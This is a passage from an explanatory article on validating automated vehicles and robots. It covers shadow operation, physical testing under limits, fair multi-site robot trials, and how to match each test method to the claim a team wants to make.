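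The virtual car's lifetime is a compromise. If a planner follows slightly too closely and takes eight seconds to use up a safe gap, a virtual car that lasts four seconds will never get dangerously close. A longer lifetime would reveal the mistake, but by then the surrounding traffic may be reacting to a real car 20 m from the virtual one.

### Saving the moments that matter

Most driving is uneventful, so Wang used a criticality index to define precise triggers that mark critical moments. *Verification and validation* describes a criticality metric based on acceleration that accounts for several ways of evading a collision.

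A simplified calculation shows why the choice of manoeuvre matters. A virtual car travels at 15 m/s towards a stopped van 20 m ahead. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 15²/(2 × 20), or about 5.6 m/s², which is fairly hard. Without braking, it would reach the van in 1.33 s, so moving 1.5 m sideways by then would take a lateral acceleration of 2 × 1.5/1.33², or about 1.7 m/s². If the next lane is free, the situation is much less critical than it appears from the braking figure alone.

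The data for each critical moment must include the seconds before the trigger. Wang's system uses a ring buffer, a fixed-size memory in which new data overwrite the oldest, and can save its contents when a trigger fires. At an assumed 500 megabytes per second, a 30-second buffer needs 15 gigabytes, while an eight-hour day of driving produces about 14 terabytes.

Anything that does not set off a trigger is lost, so the saved data can't show how many dangerous moments the triggers missed. A team can estimate that number by also saving some stretches at random and having people check them.

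### What the Darmstadt tests found

*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) demonstrates the method on two simulated cases and one real-world case, and concludes that the method can assess safety during the drive and discover unknown unsafe scenarios. Three cases are enough to show that the parts work together, but not to estimate what share of dangerous situations the method would find in everyday traffic or how many of its alarms would be worth investigating.

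Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) later added two studies in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, they applied silent testing to a lane-marking detector using adversarial images, which are altered to provoke errors. Their measures identified the detector's difficult cases. They generated the images from an existing dataset, so this study is closer to replay than to a live test.

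In the second study's field experiments, pedestrians crossed a road under more and less dangerous conditions. The team ran several virtual cars at once with different starting states. For example, one might start a little faster than the real car and another a little further left, so a single crossing tested several situations. This exposed scenarios prone to false positives, in which the software detects objects that aren't there. Because the researchers had arranged the crossings, the experiments don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary driving.

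Transforming the objects' positions corrects the geometry but cannot add objects that the real car's sensors didn't detect. As in any log from a single car, a pedestrian hidden behind a bus is missing, even if the virtual car has already passed the bus and would see her clearly. *A Needle in a Haystack* criticizes this and similar methods for relying solely on one car's sensors, which affects the "ground truth", the reference for what was really on the road. If those sensors miss a cyclist, the virtual car can drive through the cyclist without setting off a trigger. Finding such errors requires an independent reference, such as a second set of sensors or labels that people add later.

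Wang also used simulations and road tests to determine which situations the method covers. He then used the results to define its role alongside other safety validation methods, not as a replacement for them.

### How often would the emergency brakes have fired?

Shadow operation is particularly good at measuring false alarms. Suppose a delivery company runs a new emergency-braking function silently in 500 vans for 200 hours each. Over these 100,000 hours, the function would have braked 24 times. Reviewers watch the recordings and find four cases in which the driver also had to brake hard. In the other 20, the van was passing a metal plate in the road or a parked car on a bend and had no reason to brake.

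That is one false alarm per 5,000 hours. If each van is on the road for 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would make about 200 unnecessary emergency stops a year, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. Before letting any van brake by itself, the company can weigh this figure against the number of crashes the function should prevent.

Shadow operation works for emergency braking because the function has not influenced anything before its first alarm. Ordinary driving also provides many hours in which emergency braking would be wrong. The outcome usually shows whether an alarm was false, since a driver who continues at the same speed and hits nothing almost certainly didn't need to brake. Only the first alarm in each event counts, because real braking would have changed all later input.

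The result applies to a function that will assist these drivers, but it would be less useful for software that will replace them. Some alarms may occur because a driver follows the vehicle in front too closely, and software that keeps a longer gap would never get that close.

Missed alarms are harder to measure. Suppose the function is set to brake one second before a collision, but an alert driver usually responds three seconds before. The driver resolves the situation before the function should act, so the absence of a braking command can't be counted as a success or a failure.

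Collision rates are even harder to estimate in shadow operation, because a collision results from a series of actions and reactions, and the new system contributes none of them. Counting the virtual car's collisions does not solve this, because other road users can't react to that car. Real collisions are also so rare that bounding their rate takes an enormous amount of driving with the new system in control.

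### Who is wrong when the two disagree?

When the software and the incumbent disagree, the incumbent may be the one in error. Suppose a driver passes a school at 40 km/h where the limit is 30, and the software would have driven at 30. The driver is at fault. In other disagreements, both are right.

A simple count can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, reviewers have examined 10,000 junction crossings and judged both what the human driver did and what the software would have done.

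| | Driver acted correctly | Driver made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software's plan was correct | 9,700 | 150 |
| Software's plan was wrong | 100 | 50 |

The log flags crossings in which the driver and the shadow system chose differently. These are all 250 in which only one of them was wrong, 250 of the 9,700 in which both were right, and 20 of the 50 in which both were wrong. The log does not flag the other 30, in which both made the same mistake, perhaps because a tree hid a sign.

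The software's true error rate is 1.5%, but counting all 520 disagreements as software errors gives 5.2%. The software was wrong in only 23% of the flagged crossings. The log also misses a fifth of the software's mistakes, which reviewers found here only because they looked at all the crossings.

The number of disagreements is therefore a poor target for developers. They could reduce it by training the software to copy the drivers' 150 mistakes, including speeding.

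Reviewers need a standard that doesn't depend on the incumbent. *Verification and validation* proposes one for collisions, under which an automated vehicle is to blame if it crashes in a scenario where a careful and competent driver would not have. For the much more common disagreements without a crash, reviewers can use traffic rules and safety margins. Hiding which of the two plans came from the human would also help, since reviewers may otherwise favour the familiar one.

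### Shadow tests of robot upgrades

Sometimes the system in control is an older version of the software being tested. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines shadow running as one stage in upgrading a robot's skills. A new version first goes through compatibility checks and then a "sandbox", an isolated test with added noise, delays and faults. It then runs in shadow operation on the same input as the active version before it is allowed to take over. The process continues to monitor the new version afterwards and can restore the old one.

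The whole experiment was simulated, including the robot arm and the supposedly live input. For each of three skills (grasping, aligning and placing objects), the researchers prepared six improved versions and eight with planted faults. The faults included a changed input format, excessive permissions, more aggressive movements and weaker recovery after a failure.

On average, each run of the experiment produced eight cases of retry instability, in which a new version repeats its attempts too often, and only shadow running detected them. The sandbox caught 24 cases of "policy drift", and shadow running found 17 more. "Policy" here means the rules the robot must obey, not the program that controls it. The sandbox also found 18 timeouts and six cases of weaker recovery.

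Qin and colleagues report that shadow running contributed 40% of all detections. The sandbox's 48 detections would then be the other 60%, which implies that shadow running made about 32. Retry and policy cases account for 25 of those, so the remaining seven or so were probably timeouts.

Qin and colleagues explain that a robot has only one set of actuators, so the shadow version acts in a parallel simulator, where it can retry actions without controlling the robot. The test is therefore closer to Wang's virtual car than to a log of commands, and on a real robot its results would depend on how well the simulator models contact. If the simulator had the flaw that made X2Real's simulated robot grasp at a spoon repeatedly, retry instability would appear in the shadow test even if the policy were good.

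Qin and colleagues credit live timing with revealing retry instability, but the timing was simulated too, with delays they had programmed. The results show that a second test under different conditions can find planted faults that the first one misses. They don't show how many faults it would find on a real robot, where nobody knows the faults in advance. Qin and colleagues call a small pilot on real hardware a high priority.

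The researchers also estimated that without the shadow stage, the rate of unsafe activations would rise from 0 to 6.2%, while the success rate would fall only from 67.7 to 67.2%. A team that looked only at task success would therefore have seen little reason to keep the stage. The estimates came mostly from recalculating the logs of the full process. When the researchers repeated some of the runs without the shadow stage, the results differed from the estimates by less than two percentage points.

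The detection counts don't show how often shadow running raised an alarm about a good version. The complete process may have been overcautious. In a separate comparison of three deployment settings, it stopped every faulty version but had a "false-accept rate" of 54 to 64%. Since no faulty version got through, the figure presumably refers to good versions wrongly rejected. A team that discards more than half of its improvements may soon be tempted to switch the checks off.

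### What a quiet shadow period leaves open

Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest speeding up the testing of automated vehicles by running silent tests in customers' cars. A manufacturer with a large fleet of camera-equipped cars, such as Tesla, can collect far more driving data this way than a test team could. But a billion miles in shadow mode without a collision would not show that the software avoids collisions, because software that isn't in control can't cause one.

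A mileage figure becomes useful when the developer also publishes which function and version ran, in what conditions, what the triggers were, and how many alarms people reviewed and found to be false. Without these details, it is only a claim about how much driving the software processed.

A system that raises no alarms in shadow operation may still behave very differently once it is in control. Suppose version 5 of the warehouse robot's route planner runs in shadow operation for a month while version 4 drives. No alarm occurs in 1,000 trips, but on 40 of them version 5 would have taken a short cut through the packing area, while version 4 went around it. The log contains the 40 decisions to turn but not what would have happened afterwards. If one in ten of these short cuts would have ended in a collision, version 5 would cause four collisions per 1,000 trips, and the log would not reveal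 them.

Workers who are used to version 4 slowing down well before each crossing may confidently step out in front of the robot. If version 5 brakes later, the first weeks after the change could be more dangerous than one would expect from either the shadow log or a simulation with average walkers.

The 40 short cuts are still valuable because they show where the new planner would go that the old one has not. The team can recreate them in simulation, with walkers who respond to the robot, and then try them in the real packing area at low speed, with soft dummies in place of the packers.

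## Constrained physical testing: real hardware under limits

When the warehouse team lets version 5 of its planner drive through the packing area, the robot's movements finally determine what it meets next. Dummies still stand in for the packers, the robot moves slowly, and a supervisor holds a stop button. These limits make the trial acceptable, but each also narrows what the team can conclude from the result.

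### What only hardware shows

Physical trials reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots reports that a walking robot from Fauna Robotics coped with almost every floor until it tripped on an "extremely high-friction, textured carpet". Its makers then bought several carpets. At Agility Robotics, some older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time.

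Some sensor faults depend on how the policy moves the robot. Suppose a camera cable loses contact only when the robot's arm is fully extended. The old policy never extends the arm that far, so the camera works in every recording and throughout the shadow run. When a new policy reaches further, it loses the camera image in the middle of a grasp.

Stopping distance depends on many parts of the machine at once. If a robot travels at speed *v*, begins to brake *t* seconds after an obstacle appears and then slows at a constant rate *a*, it covers

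stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.2 m. With a heavy load on a dusty floor, braking might fall to 1 m/s², which increases the distance to about 1.6 m. The delay comes from the camera, the computer, the network and the brakes. Measuring the stopping distance on the floor with a tape measure accounts for all of these, including any source of delay that a team might forget if it estimated each one separately.

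Heat and wear show up only if a trial lasts long enough. At a robot rescue contest in Beijing, joint motors tended to overheat quickly under heavy loads, according to Libero's *Robot tra macerie e missioni impossibili* (2026). In Global Times's *Real-world humanoid skills tested freestyle fighting at 2nd WHRG* (2026), a competitor at another Beijing event said that the battery level and the robot's condition can change the result of the same move. Fifty short trials with a two-minute reset after each give the motors time to cool, so they provide little evidence about how the robot would perform over an eight-hour shift.

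### Which claims survive the limits

On a closed course, testers replace people and cars with dummies. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues used dummies of a child, an adult and an adult on a bicycle, along with a soft dummy car. The dummies look realistic to cameras, radar and laser scanners, and a car can hit them without damage to either. A good result supports the claim that the car detects an object of that shape and brakes in time. It doesn't show that the car would detect a real child in a bulky coat. It also doesn't show that the car would cope with a child who hesitates and turns back, because the dummy follows a set path. The test procedures require a smooth, level road with good grip, so the result may not hold on a wet hill.

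A speed cap reduces stopping distance as well as the force of a collision. By the formula above, the warehouse robot stops within 0.23 m from 0.5 m/s but needs 1.2 m from 1.5 m/s, about five times as far. A slow trial can show whether the planner chooses sensible routes and whether the robot fits between the tables, but not whether the robot stops in time at full speed. It may also make the walkers seem better at avoiding the robot than they are, since they have three times as long to step aside.

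Robot arms usually work at fixed stations, with known objects on a tidy table. An extreme example is armnet, an online service that runs a policy 20 times on a real two-armed robot, which has to press a green button and then a yellow one. Testing is cheap because the buttons spring back, so nobody has to reset the scene, and the button box scores each trial without human judgement. The results apply to pressing those buttons, but not to tasks where a mistake, such as dropping a mug or knocking over a bottle, leaves the scene changed.

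On supervised runs along a limited route, the machine does its real job among real people, with someone ready to take over. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 2,000 crossings without a collision, and the supervisor stops it 12 times. The team examines the 12 cases and concludes that the robot would have stopped by itself in seven and hit somebody in two, but it can't decide about the other three. The team can claim that the robot and this supervisor together had no collisions in 2,000 crossings, but without the supervisor the robot would probably have had between two and five.

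Even that range holds only if the supervisor changed nothing else. Pedestrians may keep their distance from an accompanied robot, and a supervisor walking two metres behind it can react much faster than a remote operator watching ten robots on a screen.

### How hard may a robot hit a hand?

Where people and robots share a workspace, testers measure contact by driving the robot into a device that stands in for a part of the body. A spring and a soft cover give the device roughly the stiffness of that body part. A sensor records the force over time, and a pressure-sensitive film shows how the force spreads over the surface.

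The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated much of the guidance in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. That specification sets separate limits for different parts of the body. For hands and fingers, it allows a force of up to 140 N if the robot traps the hand, and up to 280 N for a brief blow after which the hand can move away. It also limits pressure, because the same force does more harm through a sharp edge. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm² when spread over 1 cm² of skin, but 500 N/cm² when applied through a gripper edge with a fifth of that area.

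A simple model shows why the position of the hand matters so much. If the hand behaves like a spring, then

peak force = *v* × √(*m* × *k*)

where *v* is the speed of the contact, *k* is the stiffness of the hand and *m* is the effective mass in the collision. Assume that the robot's moving parts act like a mass of 10 kg, the hand like a mass of 0.6 kg, and *k* is 75,000 N/m. If the hand is free to move, *m* is 10 × 0.6/10.6, or about 0.57 kg, and a contact at 0.5 m/s peaks at about 103 N. If the hand lies flat on the packing table, it can't move away and *m* is the robot's full 10 kg. The peak is then 433 N, far above either limit. In this model, the robot would have to slow to about 0.16 m/s to stay below 140 N.

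The warehouse team should therefore fix its dummy hand to the table for at least some of the trials. It should test with the heaviest box, at the highest permitted speed and in the places where a hand is most likely to get trapped. A new gripper with sharper edges needs new measurements even if the software stays the same. Even good measurements of how hard a contact would be don't show how often the robot would touch anyone.

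### Six driving scenarios, four ways to run them

*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) compares four modes of testing: a closed course with real actors, a closed course with surrogates such as dummies, simulation, and mixed reality on a closed course. The researchers, from a University of Waterloo laboratory and AAA, the American motoring organisation, used one automated car, the "UW Moose", in six scenarios with pedestrians, other vehicles and road debris. They judged the modes by eight criteria and made twelve recommendations for choosing among them.

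To see the trade-offs, suppose a team wants to know what its car does when a pedestrian steps out from the kerb.

| Mode | Who steps out | Main advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actor | A person | Natural clothing, walk and hesitation | The car has to keep a safe distance, and no two crossings are quite alike |
| Surrogate | A dummy on a moving platform | The car can come very close, or even hit it | The dummy moves stiffly and takes time to set up again |
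| Simulation | A modelled person | Thousands of variants at little extra cost | The car, road and sensors are models too |
| Mixed reality | A virtual person in the real car's data | Real braking without danger to anyone | The car never has to detect a real person |

Antkiewicz and colleagues also discuss several ways of combining real and virtual data in a mixed-reality test, and the choice affects what the test covers. If testers draw the virtual pedestrian into the camera image, the car's detector has to find an artificial figure. If they add the pedestrian directly to the list of detected objects, they bypass the detector and test only planning, control and the car's physical response.

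Timing is critical in both cases. If the virtual pedestrian's position lags 0.1 s behind the car's movement, the error at 50 km/h is 1.4 m. The car might then stop just short of the pedestrian's apparent position but slightly past the correct one.

The comparison is six years old and involved one car, but the modes it used are still useful because a team can run the same scenario in two of them and look for faults that appear in only one. For example, if the car reacts late to a dummy but not to a virtual pedestrian, that suggests a fault in the detector.

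### A driverless car in tests for driver assistance

Even a track test with real hardware can fail to test what its designers intended. In October 2021, Waymo ran its driverless car through procedures that the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP and the US regulator NHTSA had written for driver-assistance and emergency-braking systems. Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, chose procedures they expected to be difficult.

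The procedures put a car on course for a collision and check whether it brakes. Waymo's car often slowed down before the danger began, so the emergency never arose. The team physically changed four of the nine kinds of test to produce the intended conflict or make it harder.

| Test | What happened in the original set-up | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out from behind parked cars | The car detected the dummy before it went behind the parked cars, and slowed down | Two more parked vehicles, with objects underneath to block the view |
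| A cyclist rides out from behind parked cars | The car detected the dummy over, between and under the parked cars | A taller vehicle in front, and objects underneath |
| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car | The car detected the stopped car over the roof of the one ahead | A taller vehicle ahead |
| A car cuts in and brakes | The car needed only gentle braking | Gaps of 6 m and 3 m instead of 10.7 m and 7.5 m |

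The track also caused problems. Waymo's car relies on a detailed map and slowed down for a nearby junction that was not part of the test. It also slowed for parked cars when it was unclear whether they were in an active lane. For the test with the child, the team removed the junction and its stop sign from the map and covered the signs on the track. One Euro NCAP procedure also prescribes the tested car's path. This makes sense when a human steers and only the emergency brake is under test, but a driverless car chooses its own path.

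Waymo's car avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes. The original test with the child showed that the car slows down early when it has detected someone who might step out, while the altered test showed that it can still brake in time without that warning. The altered test gives little evidence of how fast the car would normally approach, because the team removed the junction and covered the signs, which took away some of the cues that would normally make the car drive cautiously.

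A pass in the unaltered test could therefore mislead the public, as Schnelle and colleagues warn, because people would take it as evidence of emergency braking. Their broader statement that most of the tests didn't work as designed is harder to judge, because the other five kinds of test needed at most a change to the map and the paper doesn't describe what happened in each.

The equipment also limited the severity of the tests. The platform under the dummy car could not repeatedly brake harder than 0.5 g, or about 4.9 m/s², without damaging its wheels. The team calculated the worst injuries each scenario could cause if the tested car did not react. None of the car-to-car tests had a high probability of severe injury, so a car could pass them all without facing a crash likely to kill someone. The cyclist tests had more potential for serious harm.

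The paper recommends informing the public about safety through a programme like Waymo's own, based on simulation and road driving. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion because it would have a large say in choosing the scenarios. The paper raises a similar concern about closed courses, where whoever maps the test track could distort the results, deliberately or by accident. An outside tester would therefore want to check the map as well as the car.

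### Fair trials for robot arms

Robot arms rarely need a test track, but their trials can be unfair in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 trials of policy A in the morning and 50 of policy B in the afternoon, when the light has changed and the gripper's rubber pads have worn down. If these changes lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, B looks worse than A even when the two are equally good. An evaluator who hopes B will win may also unknowingly place a mug at a slightly easier angle or give the robot a few more seconds.

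The Toyota Research Institute used a protocol that guards against these problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) examines whether it helps to train a robot policy on many tasks before adapting it to one. A "large behavior model" is a policy with this broad training, here on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. In 1,800 real trials with two-armed robots, the team compared adapted models with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

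Evaluators ran the trials in bundles, each with one starting situation. Within a bundle, they ran every policy once, in random order, and restored the starting situation before each run, so changes in light or wear affected all the policies about equally. They restored it by moving the objects until the live camera picture matched an overlaid reference image. The evaluators never knew which policy was running. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition.

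The team broke each task into milestones and had evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. The share of milestones reached distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. One task allowed many degrees of partial success because the robot had to core an apple, unsheathe a knife, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away.

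A second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%. Scoring errors of that size would make a difference of two percentage points between policies hard to trust, even after many more trials.

The criteria should also fix when a trial ends. In one task, the robot had to turn a mug the right way up, and it succeeded more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped every run at a set time, but the operator decided when to stop the real trials. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. Two laboratories could likewise get different success rates for the same robot if they stopped trials at different times.

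The adapted models did better overall. On five long tasks that were not part of the broad training, they had a clearly higher success rate on two and completed a clearly larger share of the milestones on four. The adapted model sometimes succeeded in setting a breakfast table, which the single-task policy never did. The team also tested some tasks with new objects and at robot stations that had supplied no training data for the task. Such trials relax the tidy-table constraint one part at a time, so a team can see which change causes the failures.

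Despite the protocol, the team discovered after the trials that it had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating all the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment. There, the model trained on correctly scaled data did slightly better or about the same under familiar conditions and better under changed ones. The team also trained each model only once per comparison, so the results apply to those particular trained models. Another training run with the same method might have produced a somewhat better or worse policy.

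The TRI LBM Team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, so that differences between policies would show. Such differences become harder to detect as robots improve. Paxton (2026) reports that Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna told a recent workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes so long to get a good signal once models are doing fairly well. The TRI team sees a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring noise, since much of what it found showed up only with more trials than are usual in the field.

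### Sharing robots across many sites

A careful protocol makes a comparison fair in one laboratory but doesn't show whether the result holds elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread trials over seven universities that all had the same type of robot arm. When an evaluator requests a trial, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator chooses a scene and a task, runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100 and states which one did better.

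To turn these comparisons into a ranking, a common method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A's strength exceeds policy B's by 1, A should win about 73% of the time, and if it exceeds B's by 2, about 88%. The model ignores the task, but we learn little about which policy is stronger when both fail at a very hard one. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how difficult groups of tasks are, both in general and for each policy. The method learns these groups from the comparisons alone.

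The researchers collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking agreed more closely with the ranking from this full set than a conventional evaluation's did. The conventional evaluation gave each policy 44 trials on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But RoboArena had an advantage because its comparisons used the same scenes and tasks as the full set, while the conventional evaluation used different ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well RoboArena's ranking would predict performance at a university outside the study.

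Spreading trials across laboratories still makes the estimated success rate more accurate. Suppose a policy's true success rate varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because of differences in lighting, tables and camera positions. Even after thousands of trials, an estimate from one laboratory could differ from the average for laboratories in general by 10 points or more. The average over seven laboratories would typically be off by about 10/√7, or 4 points, if they are a fair sample of the places where people will use the robot.

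The ranking also reflects more than how far each policy got with its task. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for instance because it moved more quickly or confidently. The policies run on remote computers and send their commands over the internet. The researchers found the resulting delay negligible for tasks with stationary objects, but acknowledged that faster tasks may need a computer on site.

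A shared fleet also has to protect its robots from software submitted by outsiders. RoboArena first checks that a new policy uses the right input and output formats. A specially trained evaluator then runs the policy on a few tasks, ready to intervene, before other sites receive it. A laboratory earns one comparison for its own policies for each comparison it runs, and some institutions donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot.

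Because evaluators choose their own scenes, RoboArena is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single change, such as moving the camera. Such tests still need a fixed station. RoboDojo, for example, adds 18 real tasks on three types of robot arm to its simulated ones. Shared results can also serve as a reference for simulators. NVIDIA reports that the ranking in one of its simulated benchmarks correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

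RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face, is to be much larger. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how it offers access to more than 100 robots, from humanoids to inexpensive arms, in 140 environments. The partners plan 10,000 hours of evaluation and intend to publish every trial, including the failures. Spread evenly, the 10,000 hours would give each environment about 71 hours, enough for about 430 trials if each takes ten minutes including the reset. With 20 policies, that is about 21 trials per policy in each environment. This is fewer than Toyota's 50, so the project would be better at showing how performance varies between environments than at measuring it precisely in any one.

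O'Shei expects the published failures to be more useful than another leaderboard, because they could help developers train robots to recover from mistakes. They would also let outsiders check the scoring and look for causes that a success rate doesn't show, such as a gripper that slips only on one kind of table. But if developers train on the failures, the same scenes will no longer be a fair test of the resulting policies.

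## Matching the test method to the claim

A passed test shows that one system did well in certain cases on certain days. The claim a team wants to make is about what its system will do in use. To get from the test to the claim, the team has to accept five premises:

1. The test cases represent the operating conditions in the claim.
2. The team tested the system that it will deploy, including any people who help it.
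3. Every process that could make the claim false was present in the test.
4. The measure would have registered a failure.
5. There were enough trials.

If one of them is false, the claim may still be true, but passing the test is no longer a good reason to believe it.

### Checking the premises

Suppose the warehouse robot has made 2,000 supervised crossings without a collision, and the team wants to claim that it rarely hits anyone at crossings when running version 5 of its route planner.

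All those crossings may have taken place on weekday mornings. The team can check by laying out the conditions in the claim as a grid. Three levels of light, two kinds of floor and three levels of foot traffic give 18 combinations, and five of them may turn out to have no crossings. The team then has to test those five or leave them out of the claim. Having at least one crossing in each combination is enough to show that the test included them all. A claim about how often the robot fails also requires the combinations to appear in the same proportions as in ordinary operation, because a test made up mostly of crowded night shifts gives a different collision rate from an ordinary week.

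The remote operators who help stuck robots are easy to overlook when planning a trial. If each robot needs help six times an hour and each call takes a minute, an operator with two robots is busy for 12 minutes an hour and can usually respond at once. With ten robots, the calls fill the whole hour and robots have to wait, perhaps in the middle of an aisle. A trial with two robots per operator therefore doesn't show how a deployment with ten would perform. The simplest check is to list every difference between the trial and the planned deployment, including the computer, gripper pads and staffing, and write down why each one doesn't matter.

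To find processes that a test leaves out, the team can work backwards from the failure. The robot could hit a pedestrian because its detector misses them, it predicts their path wrongly or it brakes too late, or because the pedestrian misjudges the robot. A simulator that gives the planner everyone's exact position leaves out the detector, so a good result applies only to people the detector finds.

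Such a list can contain only causes that somebody has thought of. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation and related methods can show that a system reacts robustly to known triggering conditions (the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour) but are less suited to unknown ones. The guidance concludes that some vehicle-based tests will always be necessary.

The measure can also miss failures. If the robot logs a collision only when its bumper registers at least 20 N, it can brush against a sleeve without logging the contact. The team can check for this by causing failures on purpose, for example by pushing the robot gently against a dummy 30 times and counting how many contacts appear in the log.

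A robot can also have a clean record by chance. One that hits someone on average once in every 500 crossings would get through 20 crossings without a collision 96% of the time, but through 2,000 only about 2% of the time.

### Where each method is weakest

| Test method | Premise most at risk | Typical problem | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Every relevant process is present | The recorded world doesn't respond to the new system | Measure how far the new system's actions depart from the recorded ones |
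| Simulation | Every relevant process is present | Friction, delays, sensor faults or human reactions are missing or wrong | Run paired trials, and vary the doubtful settings |
| Shadow operation | Every relevant process is present; the measure registers failures | The new system's actions have no consequences, and disagreements with the incumbent are a poor count of its errors | List the situations that only the new system would enter, and review random stretches as well as flagged ones |
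| Constrained physical testing | The cases represent the operating conditions; the team tested what it will deploy | Dummies, tidy tables and low speeds make the task easier, and a supervisor prevents failures | Relax one limit at a time, and analyse every intervention |

In replay, a team can divide the log into four-second stretches and sort them by how far the new planner's speed and direction depart from the recorded ones. If they stay close in 90% of the stretches, the recorded input there is roughly what the planner would have received if it had been in control. The other 10% need to be simulated because the planner departs from the recorded motion.

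Varying a simulator's settings shows which of its weaknesses affect the result. For example, if a simulated gripper holds a cardboard box at every friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6, testers don't need the exact value, but if it drops the box below 0.33, they need to measure the cardboard's friction.

Adding a second method helps most if it has a different weakness. Replay and shadow operation are both open loop, so a planner can do well in both and still steer into a dangerous situation once it controls the vehicle.

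### Ten claims and the tests that suit them

In the table below, a test can settle a claim if a team that has checked the five premises could reasonably act on the result. A test that can only screen helps the team decide what to examine next. A test misleads if a false claim could easily pass it, or a true claim could easily fail it, for reasons unrelated to the claim.

| Claim | Can settle it | Can only screen | Misleads |
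|---|---|---|---|
| The new detector overlooks no more people than the old one | Replay of labelled recordings | Simulation with artificial images | Shadow operation of the two versions in different months |
| Policy B does a task better than policy A | Physical trials in random order, with evaluators who don't know which policy is running | Simulation that has ranked similar policies correctly | Replay scored by distance from the incumbent's actions |
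| The robot succeeds in at least 95% of attempts | Physical trials in the intended operating conditions | Simulation with paired trials of the same tasks | Simulation without paired trials |
| The car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million km | None of the four methods before release; monitored operation on a very large scale afterwards | Simulation weighted by how often each situation occurs | A few months of supervised driving without a crash |
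| The emergency brake fires needlessly less than once in 5,000 hours | Shadow operation in ordinary use | Replay of complete, unselected logs | Track tests of staged emergencies |
| The new software would have avoided last year's crash | Simulation, if the answer is the same for every plausible reaction of the other people involved | Re-enactment on a track with dummies | Replay with everyone else on their recorded paths |
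| A contact with a trapped hand stays below 140 N | Physical measurement with the real gripper and the heaviest load | Simulation or calculation | Replay of force readings from the old gripper |
| Workers keep a safe distance from the robot | Supervised physical runs among those workers, over several weeks | Mixed-reality tests with real people | Shadow operation, in which the workers react to the old system |
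| The detector processes every image within 100 ms, even in a crowd | Replay at full speed on the robot's own computer, with all its other software running | Shadow operation beside the old version | Replay on a workstation that waits for each result |
| The policy steers back after a small error | Physical tests with deliberate disturbances | Simulation | Replay, in which the vehicle never leaves its recorded path |

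No test method is a good match for the claim about fatal crashes, because such crashes are so rare. A team can only gather indirect evidence, such as simulated crash rates and the results of difficult track tests, and then release the system in stages.

For the past crash, even the best method listed gives a clear answer only if the result doesn't depend on how the other driver is assumed to react, and it often does. If the new software avoids the crash when the other driver reacts within a second but not when they take a second and a half, more simulations of the same scene won't show whether it would have prevented the actual crash. The team can still report the range of reaction times for which the software avoids the crash.

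During shadow operation, the old version uses part of the computer's capacity, so passing a timing test is more informative than failing one. The new version may fail only because it is sharing the computer.

The name of a method is not enough to choose a test. For the 95% claim, simulation appears both as a screen and as a misleading test, depending on whether the team has run paired trials. For timing, replay also appears in two columns, depending on which computer runs the software and whether playback pauses for the software to catch up.

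### Why "simulation" is not specific enough

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) develop this argument for automated vehicles in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*. They distinguish a test method, a general way of running a test, from a test bench, the hardware and software that carry it out. A test bench usually offers several models or devices for the same purpose. The combination that testers use for a test case, together with all its settings, is a test bench configuration.

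Steimle and colleagues argue that testers should assign test cases to specific test bench configurations. A method's general features can rule it out in advance, as when a purely simulated test can't reveal a loose cable. But the word "simulation" doesn't specify what the testers have modelled or how well, so Steimle and colleagues consider it insufficient to choose among the four test modes in Antkiewicz and colleagues' recommendations.

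Their approach builds on a classification that Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2019), in *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach*, had worked out earlier. It starts from what an automated vehicle exchanges with its surroundings and its driver or user. By comparing a completely real test vehicle with a completely simulated one, they derived ten things that a test has to supply:

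- the system under test
- the behaviour of the driver or user
- the vehicle's motion
- the sensors that observe the surroundings
- the sensors that determine the vehicle's position
- fixed surroundings, such as kerbs and trees
- movable objects
- weather and light
- wireless communication with others
- the remaining parts of the vehicle that the tested system needs

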